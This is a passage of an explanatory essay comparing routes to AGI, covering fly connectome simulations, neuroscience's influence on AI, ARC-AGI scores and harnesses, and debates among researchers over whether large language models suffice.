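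In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled 64 types of cell involved in seeing motion to measure what wiring leaves undetermined. The connectome fixed the connections, which left 734 unknown numbers, such as how fast each type of cell responds. With random values for these, the model predicted well whether cells prefer light or dark, but badly which cells respond to a particular direction of movement. After the researchers trained the unknown values on a motion-detection task, the best models got both largely right. But in some trained models that did the task almost as well, cells that respond to upward movement in real flies responded to downward movement instead, so the wiring and the task together did not determine how the circuit works.

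Two preprints from late 2026 put an untrained connectome into a simulated body. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, first tested 15 pathways with known roles, using criteria they had written down in advance. Seven passed. The failures were informative:

- The escape neuron did not trigger the jump muscle, because in real flies the two communicate through an electrical connection that the map does not record.
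- Some steering neurons work by reducing activity, which has no effect in a model that is silent to begin with.
- Any smell activated 68% of the cells in the fly's main learning centre, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Turning down one class of synapse to 15% of its strength largely fixed this.

Their simulated fly then reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of walled arenas. When they shuffled the connections but kept the number each neuron had, it reached 18%. This looks like strong evidence that wiring alone can produce purposeful behaviour.

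In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) rebuilt the experiment and disagreed. A hand-written rule compared the smell on the left and right and turned the fly, while the brain model supplied only one number, for how attractive the smell was. Minnick and colleagues disclose this rule, and one of their tests supports the criticism. When they replaced the number with a constant, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources, up from almost none. The real wiring did produce the right number from the smell, unlike the shuffled wiring, but it did not compute which way to turn.

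In Muñoz Arias's own tests, the wiring produced some behaviours but not others. He ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly. Sugar made both extend the proboscis, and a leg joint resisted a push, even after he replaced the muscles with simulated motors. Neither fly could stand, walk in a coordinated way on six legs or fly stably without an added controller. The flies still fed when he shuffled connections among neurons of the same type, but not when he shuffled the strengths of connections. Feeding therefore did not require an exact copy of every connection, though the leg reflex did depend on finer detail.

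Training can hide such gaps. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds a connectome into a controller that learns to move a body, but Minnick and colleagues point out that a trained interface can make a body walk regardless of the wiring. Another group used such an interface to make a simulated fly walk with a worm's connectome.

So a map of connections is not yet an emulation, even for an animal with 170,000 neurons. Most of the missing information is of known kinds, including electrical connections, chemical signals and the properties of individual cells, and better measurements could supply it. A human brain has over half a million times as many neurons, and nobody has mapped the wiring of even a whole mouse brain.

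### What AI has taken from neuroscience

Borrowing principles from the brain has by far the best record, although people dispute how much credit neuroscience deserves. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and three colleagues argued in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017) that the brain can suggest new algorithms and support existing ones, since finding a method in the brain suggests that it could be part of a general intelligence. They did not think that engineers should copy biology strictly.

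Artificial neural networks are the clearest example of AI borrowing from the brain. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in the late 1950s as a simplified model of neurons whose connections change with experience. But networks became useful through training by gradient descent. Leadholm and colleagues note that the usual way of calculating the gradient conflicts with several facts about real neurons.

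Convolution also came from neuroscience, although engineers could have reached the same design without studying the brain. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges in small parts of the visual field. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this pattern in 1980, and Yann LeCun later trained a similar one by gradient descent.

With *temporal-difference learning*, much of the influence went the other way. The method learns to predict reward from the difference between successive predictions:

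surprise = reward + new prediction − old prediction

Suppose a bell always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the learner predicts nothing when the bell rings, so the juice brings a surprise of 1. The learner raises its prediction at the bell until it reaches 1, after which the juice brings a surprise of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice then doesn't arrive, the surprise is −1. Dopamine cells in monkeys respond in much this way. But as Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) points out, Rich Sutton and Andrew Barto described the algorithm in the 1980s, years before anyone connected it with dopamine. They drew on psychologists' studies of animal learning, not on studies of the brain. The dopamine finding is a good example of what Hassabis and his colleagues meant by support for an existing method.

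The claim about attention is the weakest of the four. Some image networks imitated the eye by looking at one part of a picture at a time, but the attention in today's language models came from work on machine translation. It compares every word with many others at once, which is quite unlike a person's narrow focus.

LeCun's current research programme borrows just as loosely from the brain. His Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is meant to learn a *world model*, which predicts how the world will change. A network that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel uses capacity on details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA instead compresses both frames into shorter descriptions and predicts the second description from the first. But a network that described every frame identically would always predict perfectly, so designers have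 to add something to prevent identical descriptions, such as making the second description with a slowly changing copy of the network.

Meta, where LeCun then worked, reported in 2025 that V-JEPA 2 had learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model planned a robot arm's movements by predicting their results, and it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. LeCun has since left to develop such models at a start-up, AMI Labs. V-JEPA 2's performance supports predicting in compressed form, but it is little evidence for copying the brain. JEPA takes from the brain only the general idea that minds predict, and its networks and training are standard deep learning.

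The history of flight supports borrowing from nature more than ignoring it, though people often object to copying the brain by pointing out that aircraft don't flap their wings. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards twist their wingtips to keep their balance, and the brothers controlled their aircraft by twisting its wings, but they used propellers for thrust. They could choose well what to copy because they had a partial theory of flight and could test wings in a wind tunnel. We have no comparable theory of intelligence, so it is harder to know which features of the brain to copy.

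Zador answers that aircraft and birds do different jobs. No aircraft, for example, can swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. People want AGI to match human abilities, and he argues that only a machine with a brain-like structure will do so. He wrote this in 2019, when neural networks came nowhere near a four-year-old in language or reasoning, as he noted. Language models have since made that comparison out of date without becoming noticeably more brain-like. They did so by training on human writing, an option his argument overlooks.

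His claim has held up better for physical skills, which no one can learn from text alone. In *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave like the real one. An artificial beaver, for instance, would have to build a dam. Passing that test with ordinary deep learning and more data would remove much of the remaining reason to think AGI requires copying the brain.

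## ARC-AGI: the routes compared on one test

ARC-AGI is the closest thing to a shared test of the routes. François Chollet introduced it in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Developers have since attempted it with hand-built programs, evolutionary searches, small neural networks and general language models.

Chollet considers skill at a task poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough rules or training data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, so each ARC-AGI puzzle has its own hidden rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The rules use ideas that almost everyone picks up in childhood, such as counting and movement. ARC Prize, which Chollet co-founded, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

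### One small puzzle

ARC grids have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The invented puzzle below is much smaller. Each digit is a colour, 0 is an empty cell, and slashes separate the rows.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 3 2 0 |
| Example 2 | 4 0 0 / 0 0 1 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 4 0 1 |
| Test | 0 0 6 / 0 5 0 / 0 7 0 | ? |

The first example fits a rule that moves only the highest cell to the bottom row. The second example excludes that rule, because both cells move. Most people conclude that coloured cells fall, and answer 0 0 0 / 0 5 0 / 0 7 6, with the 5 resting on the 7. Neither example shows one cell resting on another, but people expect objects to be solid.

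A program also has to choose among rules that fit the examples, and one common method is to prefer the shortest. Storing both example outputs cell by cell takes 2 × 9 × log₂(10), or about 60 bits, and doesn't help with the test grid. If "let everything fall" is one of 64 built-in operations, naming it takes 6 bits, but the rule is this short only because someone built that operation in.

ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that exhaustive search can solve and usually combines two or more rules in each puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, uses small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal.

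### Public, semi-private and private sets

ARC-AGI-2 has three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, as well as a public training set. Lemes de Oliveira, Bobokhonov and colleagues (2026), in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, list who can see each one:

- Anyone can download the *public* set with its answers. Developers can tune their systems on it, and the answers may end up in a language model's training data.
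- ARC Prize does not publish the *semi-private* set, but companies' servers receive the puzzles when it tests their models. The live leaderboard of its yearly contest on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, also uses this set.
- The *private* set decides the contest. Only entries that run without internet access attempt it.

A public score may therefore reflect tuning that would not help on hidden puzzles. Budgets also differ. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists a budget of $50 per contest entry for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each, while a company can spend far more on its own model.

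Between two and ten people tried each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that untrained people can solve every puzzle. A typical person would not necessarily solve all 120.

### Searching through hand-written operations

A hand-built program search won the first contest, in 2020. A competitor using the name icecuber wrote a library of grid operations, and the program tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. It solved about 20% of the private puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the original version, but later only 1.6% of the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2, at about 13 cents a puzzle. A library of 100 operations allows 100 one-step programs but 100 million four-step ones, so the search quickly becomes impractical for puzzles that combine several rules.

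*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a 2026 program by Case and Danger. AlexNot also has no neural network, but it searches more selectively. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on ideas such as movement and counting guide an evolutionary search. The search keeps the programs that best compress the examples, meaning those that are short and make few mistakes.

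AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public set of ARC-AGI-2, equivalent to 16 of the 120 puzzles. It used 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle, which cost $0.000035. Case and Danger put this on a par with the top three scores in the 2025 contest, but those scores were on the private set. With only 120 puzzles, a true success rate anywhere from about 8% to 21% could produce this score. Even so, the result is evidence against the common expectation that purely symbolic programs cannot learn unfamiliar rules.

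Case and Danger also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 contest, and the combination scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard. NVARC is a four-billion-parameter language model that NVIDIA researchers fine-tuned for these puzzles. Alone, it scored 24.03% on the private set, at about 20 cents a puzzle. Case and Danger conclude that the combination is better than either part, which is probably right. But if the 31.53% comes from the live leaderboard, some of the 7.5-point gain over NVARC could be due to differences between the semi-private and private sets.

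### Evolving what a language model writes

Jeremy Berman replaced the hand-written library with a language model. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* describes his December 2024 version, in which the model wrote Python functions. The program scored each function on the examples and prompted the model to improve the best ones. This version solved 53.6% of ARC-AGI-1.

The 2025 version evolves instructions in plain English, such as "let every coloured cell fall until something stops it". Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* reports 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 a puzzle and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $30. English can express rules that are awkward to program, but a language model has to carry out the instructions and may make mistakes, whereas a computer runs Python exactly as written.

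Much of the ability came from the language model. Grok 4, the main model in the 2025 version, solved about 16% of ARC-AGI-2 by itself for about $2 a puzzle. The evolutionary search therefore nearly doubled the score at roughly 15 times the cost. As with AlphaEvolve, measuring how much selection adds would require a comparison with plain sampling at the same cost.

Another system, SOAR, also trains its language model on records of its own searches. According to ARC Prize, it solved up to 52% of ARC-AGI-1 without hand-written operations or a collection of human solutions.

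### Small networks trained on the puzzles

The Tiny Recursive Model has only about seven million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate internal state, and repeatedly passes both through the same network so that each pass can correct the last. ARC Prize gave it first place among the 2025 papers and lists scores of about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. It solved about 6% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set, at roughly $2 a puzzle.

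CompressARC, from *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (2025), learns from even less. It starts with random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a gaming graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. It learns from neither set in advance, so most of that gap must come from the training puzzles being easier.

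In September 2026 the IT company Cognizant reported that a network with 75 million parameters had solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 set after about four hours of training and testing on one chip. It solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) explains that the project began as an attempt to guide an evolutionary search. The search worked less well than hoped, and the network built to supply it with candidates was better at solving the tasks.

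These networks don't need text from the internet, but their designers tailored them to the puzzles. Cognizant's network, for example, preserves the two-dimensional layout of the grid and trains on altered copies of the examples.

### General models on ARC-AGI-2

General models improved much faster. A preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, at about $200 a puzzle. The o3 that ARC Prize tested on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 solved 3.0%. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 90.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 92.5%.

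| System | What people designed for the puzzles | ARC-AGI-2 score | Set | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icecuber | Library of operations, search | 1.6% | semi-private | $0.13 |
| AlexNot | Pattern-matchers, evolutionary search | 13.33% | public | $0.000035 |
| Tiny Recursive Model | Training on altered puzzles | about 6% | semi-private | about $2 |
| NVARC | Fine-tuning for the puzzles | 24.03% | private | $0.20 |
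| Berman | Evolutionary search, prompts | 29.4% | semi-private | about $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Undisclosed | 92.5% | semi-private | "negligible" (Alberto) |

The general model leads by too much for differences between the sets to explain. It also needs no separate search program. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, calls the model's cost negligible, though AlexNot almost certainly costs less. The costs in the table exclude model training and the time people spent writing operations, so they understate the cost of both language models and hand-built programs.

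OpenAI has not disclosed how much of the model's training was aimed at puzzles like these. A company can pay people to write many similar puzzles and record their reasoning. Hidden test sets prevent a model from memorising the answers, but they don't prevent it from being trained on the format. Some of the human design may therefore be in the training data, where outsiders can't measure it.

### General models on ARC-AGI-3

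ARC-AGI-3 scores a level by how many actions the player takes compared with people:

level score = (human actions ÷ the system's actions)², up to a maximum of 100%.

If people typically finish a level in 20 actions, a model that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 200 scores 1%. A model can therefore score very low by solving levels slowly as well as by failing them, and halving its actions can quadruple its score.

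| Model | 2026 | Score with the standard harness |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier model tested at launch | March | below 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 learned to rotate a container and to pour paint, but never learned that it had to line up the container before pouring. The models also mistook new games for existing ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions on the wrong rules.

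Astra did much better. It wrote notes to itself in a compact notation of its own, recording the positions of objects, the rules and its next moves. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step identifies a coloured mechanism.

Either better general reasoning or practice on similar games could have produced this improvement. Such practice was possible because Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares Opus 5's score with its results on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, where it improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8. In one Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this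 pattern is consistent with training on games of the same genre, though his test can't establish what data Anthropic used.

September's scores may no longer be the best, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. In December, *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it the latest frontier model.

### What the harness contributed

A harness is the software that passes a game to a model and returns its moves. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses two of OpenAI's own features. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and the other condenses long conversations so that it can still use earlier work. The table gives results from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, with costs to the nearest thousand dollars:

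| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points more with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and maximum reasoning. Preserved reasoning therefore can't explain the whole gain. Much of it probably came from better access to earlier moves and their results.

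The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, so a small amount of general design made a very large difference. The gain also depended on a capable model. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score to only 38.3%. That is nearly five times its official score of 7.8%, rather than the triple given in the title, so the two scores probably come from different sets of games.

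A harness built around particular games is much less useful on others. The Decoder reports that one hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game its designers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepts general settings open to all customers, as long as the tester reports the settings and their cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

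In a third set-up, Astra could also run code, and it wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to find a path, handle combat and predict the patrols, then another to check those predictions against the game. By contrast, icecuber used one set of operations, written by hand, for all the puzzles.

### Chollet's position and the objections to it

Chollet favours program search guided by deep learning. A neural network would quickly estimate which operations are promising, and a search would combine them into a program and check it against the examples. If the network narrowed 100 operations to five at each step, the number of four-step programs would fall from 100 million to 625. In 2024, ARC Prize argued for combining the two methods, saying that adding training examples amounts to memorising answers and that brute-force search shows skill without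 intelligence.

Some direct evidence suggests that the two methods complement each other. Networks trained to write a program and networks trained to draw the answer solve different puzzles, even when they share an architecture and training puzzles. AlexNot's combination with NVARC also fits this pattern. But the 2026 scores do not show that builders must design the combination. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, without program search or a code interpreter outside the model.

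Chollet can reply that the model does the searching itself. He suggested in 2024 that o3 searched among possible chains of written reasoning, which would be a form of program search in ordinary language. OpenAI has not published enough about its models to settle this. A critic could accept the description and still reject the recommendation, because a language model can learn from records of successful searches and then solve similar puzzles without a separate search. SOAR already takes the first step by training a language model on such records.

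In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls Astra's symbolic models of the games "extraordinarily vindicating" for his long advocacy of hybrids. The models' usefulness supports his view that intelligent systems need explicit representations, but it gives less support to building a symbolic component by hand, because Astra produced the notation itself. Marcus also says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

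In a comment reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog, Chollet wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 demonstrates more than memorised skill but "says rather little" about how close a system is to human intelligence. ARC Prize likewise does not claim that Astra is AGI, even though, with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

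## Large language models and the debate over how to classify them

The general models that overtook purpose-built systems on ARC-AGI do not clearly belong to any single route. A large language model (LLM) starts as a fairly short program with random weights, then trains on an enormous amount of human writing and acquires abilities that nobody programmed into it. Advocates of every route, and those who want to copy the brain, can recognize parts of their own approach in this process but also object to some of it.

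### What people designed, what training found and what came from culture

Llama 3 is a convenient example because Meta published many of its details. People designed its architecture, the transformer, which passes text through a stack of layers and lets each word draw on the words before it. They also chose the objective for the first stage of training, called *pretraining*, which was to predict the next token, and selected the documents to train it on. They then used ratings and rewards to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers now also give models tools such as code interpreters.

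Gradient descent then set the 70 billion weights of one version over about 15 trillion tokens, and nobody decided what any of those weights should do. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy* (2025) that pretraining stores knowledge and, separately, builds small internal procedures for completing patterns. These procedures allow *in-context learning*, in which a model learns from its prompt without any change to its weights. Karpathy recalled an experiment in which a network received pairs of numbers from a straight line. Given (1, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 7), for example, such a network should pair 4 with 9. The researchers found signs that the network's layers were doing something like gradient descent on the examples.

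The text came from human culture, and it contains proofs, working programs and arguments as well as facts. Karpathy's early work at OpenAI suggests how much this matters. He tried to train agents from scratch to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but they clicked at random and hardly ever earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. Developers now build such agents on top of a language model, and the agents are much more competent. Computers and training methods have also improved since then, but a network that can already read a web page depends far less on chance to earn rewards.

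| Camp | Reason to claim LLMs | Reason to disown them |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-specified | People wrote the text and chose the data, objective and rewards | Nobody entered the knowledge as rules, and people can't easily read it from the weights |
| Seed | A short program with random weights acquires nearly all its knowledge | It needs trillions of words, and its weights normally stop changing after training |
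| Hybrid | LLMs read and write symbols and use symbolic tools | The main component is a single neural network |
| Evolved | Many small, scored improvements produced procedures that nobody designed | Gradient descent adjusts one network, without a population or selection |
| Copying the brain | Neural networks began as simplified models of neurons | The transformer came from work on machine translation |

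In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) draws a family tree of AI methods that puts LLMs on the neural branch, with no symbolic ancestors. The tree is a fair account of where the methods came from, but it leaves out where the models' knowledge came from. AlphaGo Zero learned from games against itself, whereas an LLM learns from what people have already worked out. LLMs are therefore a poor test of whether a machine could reach general intelligence without human knowledge, but they support Lenat's view that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge.

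### Is pretraining a crude form of evolution?

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". A newborn zebra, like Zador's colts, has a brain that evolution has already prepared, while a network starts with random weights. Karpathy calls this the cold start problem in his essay *Animals vs Ghosts*, which MarketNews reproduces. Developers are not going to rerun evolution, so they first train the network to imitate internet documents and then use reinforcement learning. Karpathy thinks this produces a different kind of mind, more like a ghost than an animal.

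Patel objected that the genomic bottleneck prevents evolution from handing down knowledge this way. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights need nearly 190 times the storage capacity of the human genome, so evolution must have passed on mainly a way of learning. Karpathy largely agreed. He suspects that stored knowledge even holds models back by making them rely too much on what is already on the internet. He would like researchers to remove much of it and keep a "cognitive core" of problem-solving procedures.

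Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, had proposed a different comparison in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021):

| Person | AI system |
|---|---|
| Genome | The code that people write to train and run the network |
| Learning during life | Training |
| An adult's thinking | The trained network |

Evolution is missing from this comparison because engineers design the learning algorithms. Byrnes thinks automated search suits programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, have simple principles but may take weeks to test properly, so a search can try very few. A search may also find an inefficient version of a simple idea. For example, a network that learns to sort a list by multiplying matrices will be far slower than an ordinary sorting program. AutoML-Zero did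 rediscover gradient descent by search, but only on tasks small enough to test thousands of candidates a second.

In-context learning fits Byrnes's comparison less well, because training produced it without anyone designing it. He acknowledged in 2021 that GPT-3 could learn in a limited sense as text passed through its layers, but doubted this kind of learning would be enough for AGI.

Quintin Pope also compares training to learning within a lifetime in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Some researchers expect AI to make a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in ability like the one humans made after a long period of slow evolution. Like Hanson, Pope attributes the human jump to culture, which preserves part of what each generation learns. He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. He calculates that culture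 advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives.

The ratio depends on counting one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, which is little more than a guess. But a much smaller ratio would still explain a sudden jump. AI developers put most of their computation into one large training run, rather than training billions of networks, deleting them all and then making one small change to the design. Pope therefore sees no comparable source of sudden gains for AI models. He still thinks rapid progress is possible if AI systems start doing AI research or gathering their own training data.

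Neither comparison makes LLMs a success for the evolved route. Karpathy's is about pretraining's purpose of providing a starting point, and gradient descent provides one without breeding models.

### Can a model learn after its weights stop changing?

Developers normally fix a model's weights once training ends. This is not a serious limitation if pretraining corresponds to evolution, because a person's genes are fixed too and the model can learn in context. But if pretraining corresponds to a lifetime, the finished model is like an adult who can no longer form lasting memories.

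Karpathy compares a model's weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, and the prompt to working memory. According to Patel, Llama's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while the model stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its prompt, some 35 million times as much. But a model could store every detail of a textbook without understanding it.

Byrnes proposes a test of this in the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). The test is to train an LLM on text with all linear algebra removed, then put linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books, because each concept builds on earlier ones and an LLM has only a fixed number of layers to work through them before it writes a token. For the next token, it starts again at the first layer.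 A student's brain, by contrast, changes as she reads, so earlier concepts are already familiar when she reaches later ones.

Another participant replied that the model could write itself a simpler explanation, which its early layers could then use. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that the model would find them just as unintelligible. He said that nobody had run the experiment. GPT-6 Astra's notes on ARC-AGI-3 helped the model master unfamiliar games without changing its weights, which gives the participant's argument some support. But the rules of a game build on each other much less than the concepts of linear algebra do.

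Developers could also put new information into the weights. Another comment cites February 2026 work by the company Sakana in which a second network reads a document and almost immediately generates changes to an LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the problem of continual learning may be easier than it seems. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, but people could dispute whether he was right because there is no agreed test.

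### What Sutton, LeCun and Sutskever think is missing

Rich Sutton mainly objects to learning from what people have written. He told Patel, in *Richard Sutton* (2025), that a system trained to imitate people has no goal in the world and no result that shows whether it acted well. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) describes him showing a video of an infant examining toys to illustrate gaining new knowledge through experience. He and David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, predict an "era of experience" in which AI systems learn from their own interactions. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) also describes this shift.

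Rich Sutton's "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximations. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton also estimates that LLMs represent about a quarter of intelligence.

Patel replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast that human text may be like fossil fuel, which will run out but was not a dead end for civilisation. Developers already use reinforcement learning after pretraining, so much of the dispute is about whether starting with human text helps. Karpathy's failed web agents suggest that it does, but they don't show that a model can keep improving this way once it knows most of what people have written.

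Yann LeCun thinks scaling LLMs won't be enough to reach AGI because an agent needs a world model to plan. Supporters of this view often cite how little experience people need to learn a skill. A Transformer article on alternatives to scaling compares the roughly 50 supervised hours its writer needed to pass a driving test with the more than 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven, plus billions in simulation. But the learner had already spent years finding out how objects and people move. Waymo's driving system is also not an LLM, so the comparison exposes a weakness of machine learning in general, which LeCun's methods would have to overcome too.

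Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder of OpenAI, describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling. He thinks the field must now return to research, "just with big computers", because current models generalise much less well than people. His view is notable because his own work did much to establish scaling, but his proposal doesn't specify which route to take.

The companies founded on these ideas have so far offered more plans than results. Sutton and Javed's Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts. Its scientific basis includes *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), in which Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained ordinary deep networks on long series of tasks. The networks gradually lost the ability to learn, until they did no better than shallow ones. The remedy, continual backpropagation,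 preserves that ability by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units. Losing the ability to learn new things is a different problem from forgetting old ones, so Sutton's claim that the same ideas make forgetting "totally curable" needs its own evidence.

V-JEPA 2's robot results predate LeCun's company, AMI Labs. Transformer reports that at least one other start-up has not disclosed what it is doing. World models are already used to generate images and train self-driving cars.

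### What 76% of researchers doubted

In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Van der Weij notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Academics have less commercial interest in scaling, but they also have less access to the largest models and more reason to favour methods they can afford.

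The question was about scaling alone, but companies have also added long written reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools. The 76% could therefore be right even if a descendant of today's LLMs becomes an AGI. One reader of Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* expects AGI to be an LLM with "some extra stuff" attached. According to The Decoder, 60% of respondents thought that at least half the methods would have to be symbolic to achieve human-like reasoning. It's unclear how to count the methods in a model that writes and runs its own programs.

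The doubters also disagree about what to do instead. R&D World reports that Sutton publicly praised Gary Marcus for being the first to argue that LLMs have limitations, and it describes this as a change of course for Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*. But Marcus wants hybrids with specialised parts, while Sutton wants systems that depend less on what people already know. The survey is evidence of doubt about one method, but it gives little support to any particular alternative.

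Even if AGI requires a new paradigm, it may not be far away. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main discoveries behind LLMs. The first two date from the 1950s and 1967, but the last four came in 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. The shrinking gaps partly reflect the choice of events, since the list includes chatbots but omits the 1980s work on training multi-layer networks. Still, the list is a good reason not to assume that AGI is decades away just because it needs a new idea.

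### The record since the survey

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The best score therefore rose by about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

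METR, a research group, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put GPT-5 at about three and a half hours, but a later correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, 16 hours being the most its tasks could reliably measure.

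These figures are strong evidence against the claim that progress had stalled. They are weaker evidence that LLMs will reach AGI, because no score on either scale corresponds to AGI and the tests don't directly measure whether a model can keep learning for months.

Marcus's prediction that GPT-5 would disappoint was the easiest sceptical prediction to check. Many users were unimpressed at its launch, and the index rose slightly more slowly than average in the months before it. But progress then sped up, which counts against his broader claim that scaling had begun to fade. He also cited Meta's Llama 4 as a model that "fell off the curve", but one company's weak model is little evidence against a method that continued to work for others. His 2022 argument that scaling would not solve the "core problems" is harder to judge, because models still give unreliable answers and nobody has agreed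 how few would count as a solution.

One part of Sublime's January 2024 argument has held up less well. His examples of the limits of deep networks included AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft II, which could not adapt to maps it had not trained on. By September 2026, a general model could work out the rules of unfamiliar games as it played them. Sublime also required an AGI to remember earlier problems and avoid repeating its mistakes, which is closer to what Byrnes and Sutton still consider missing.

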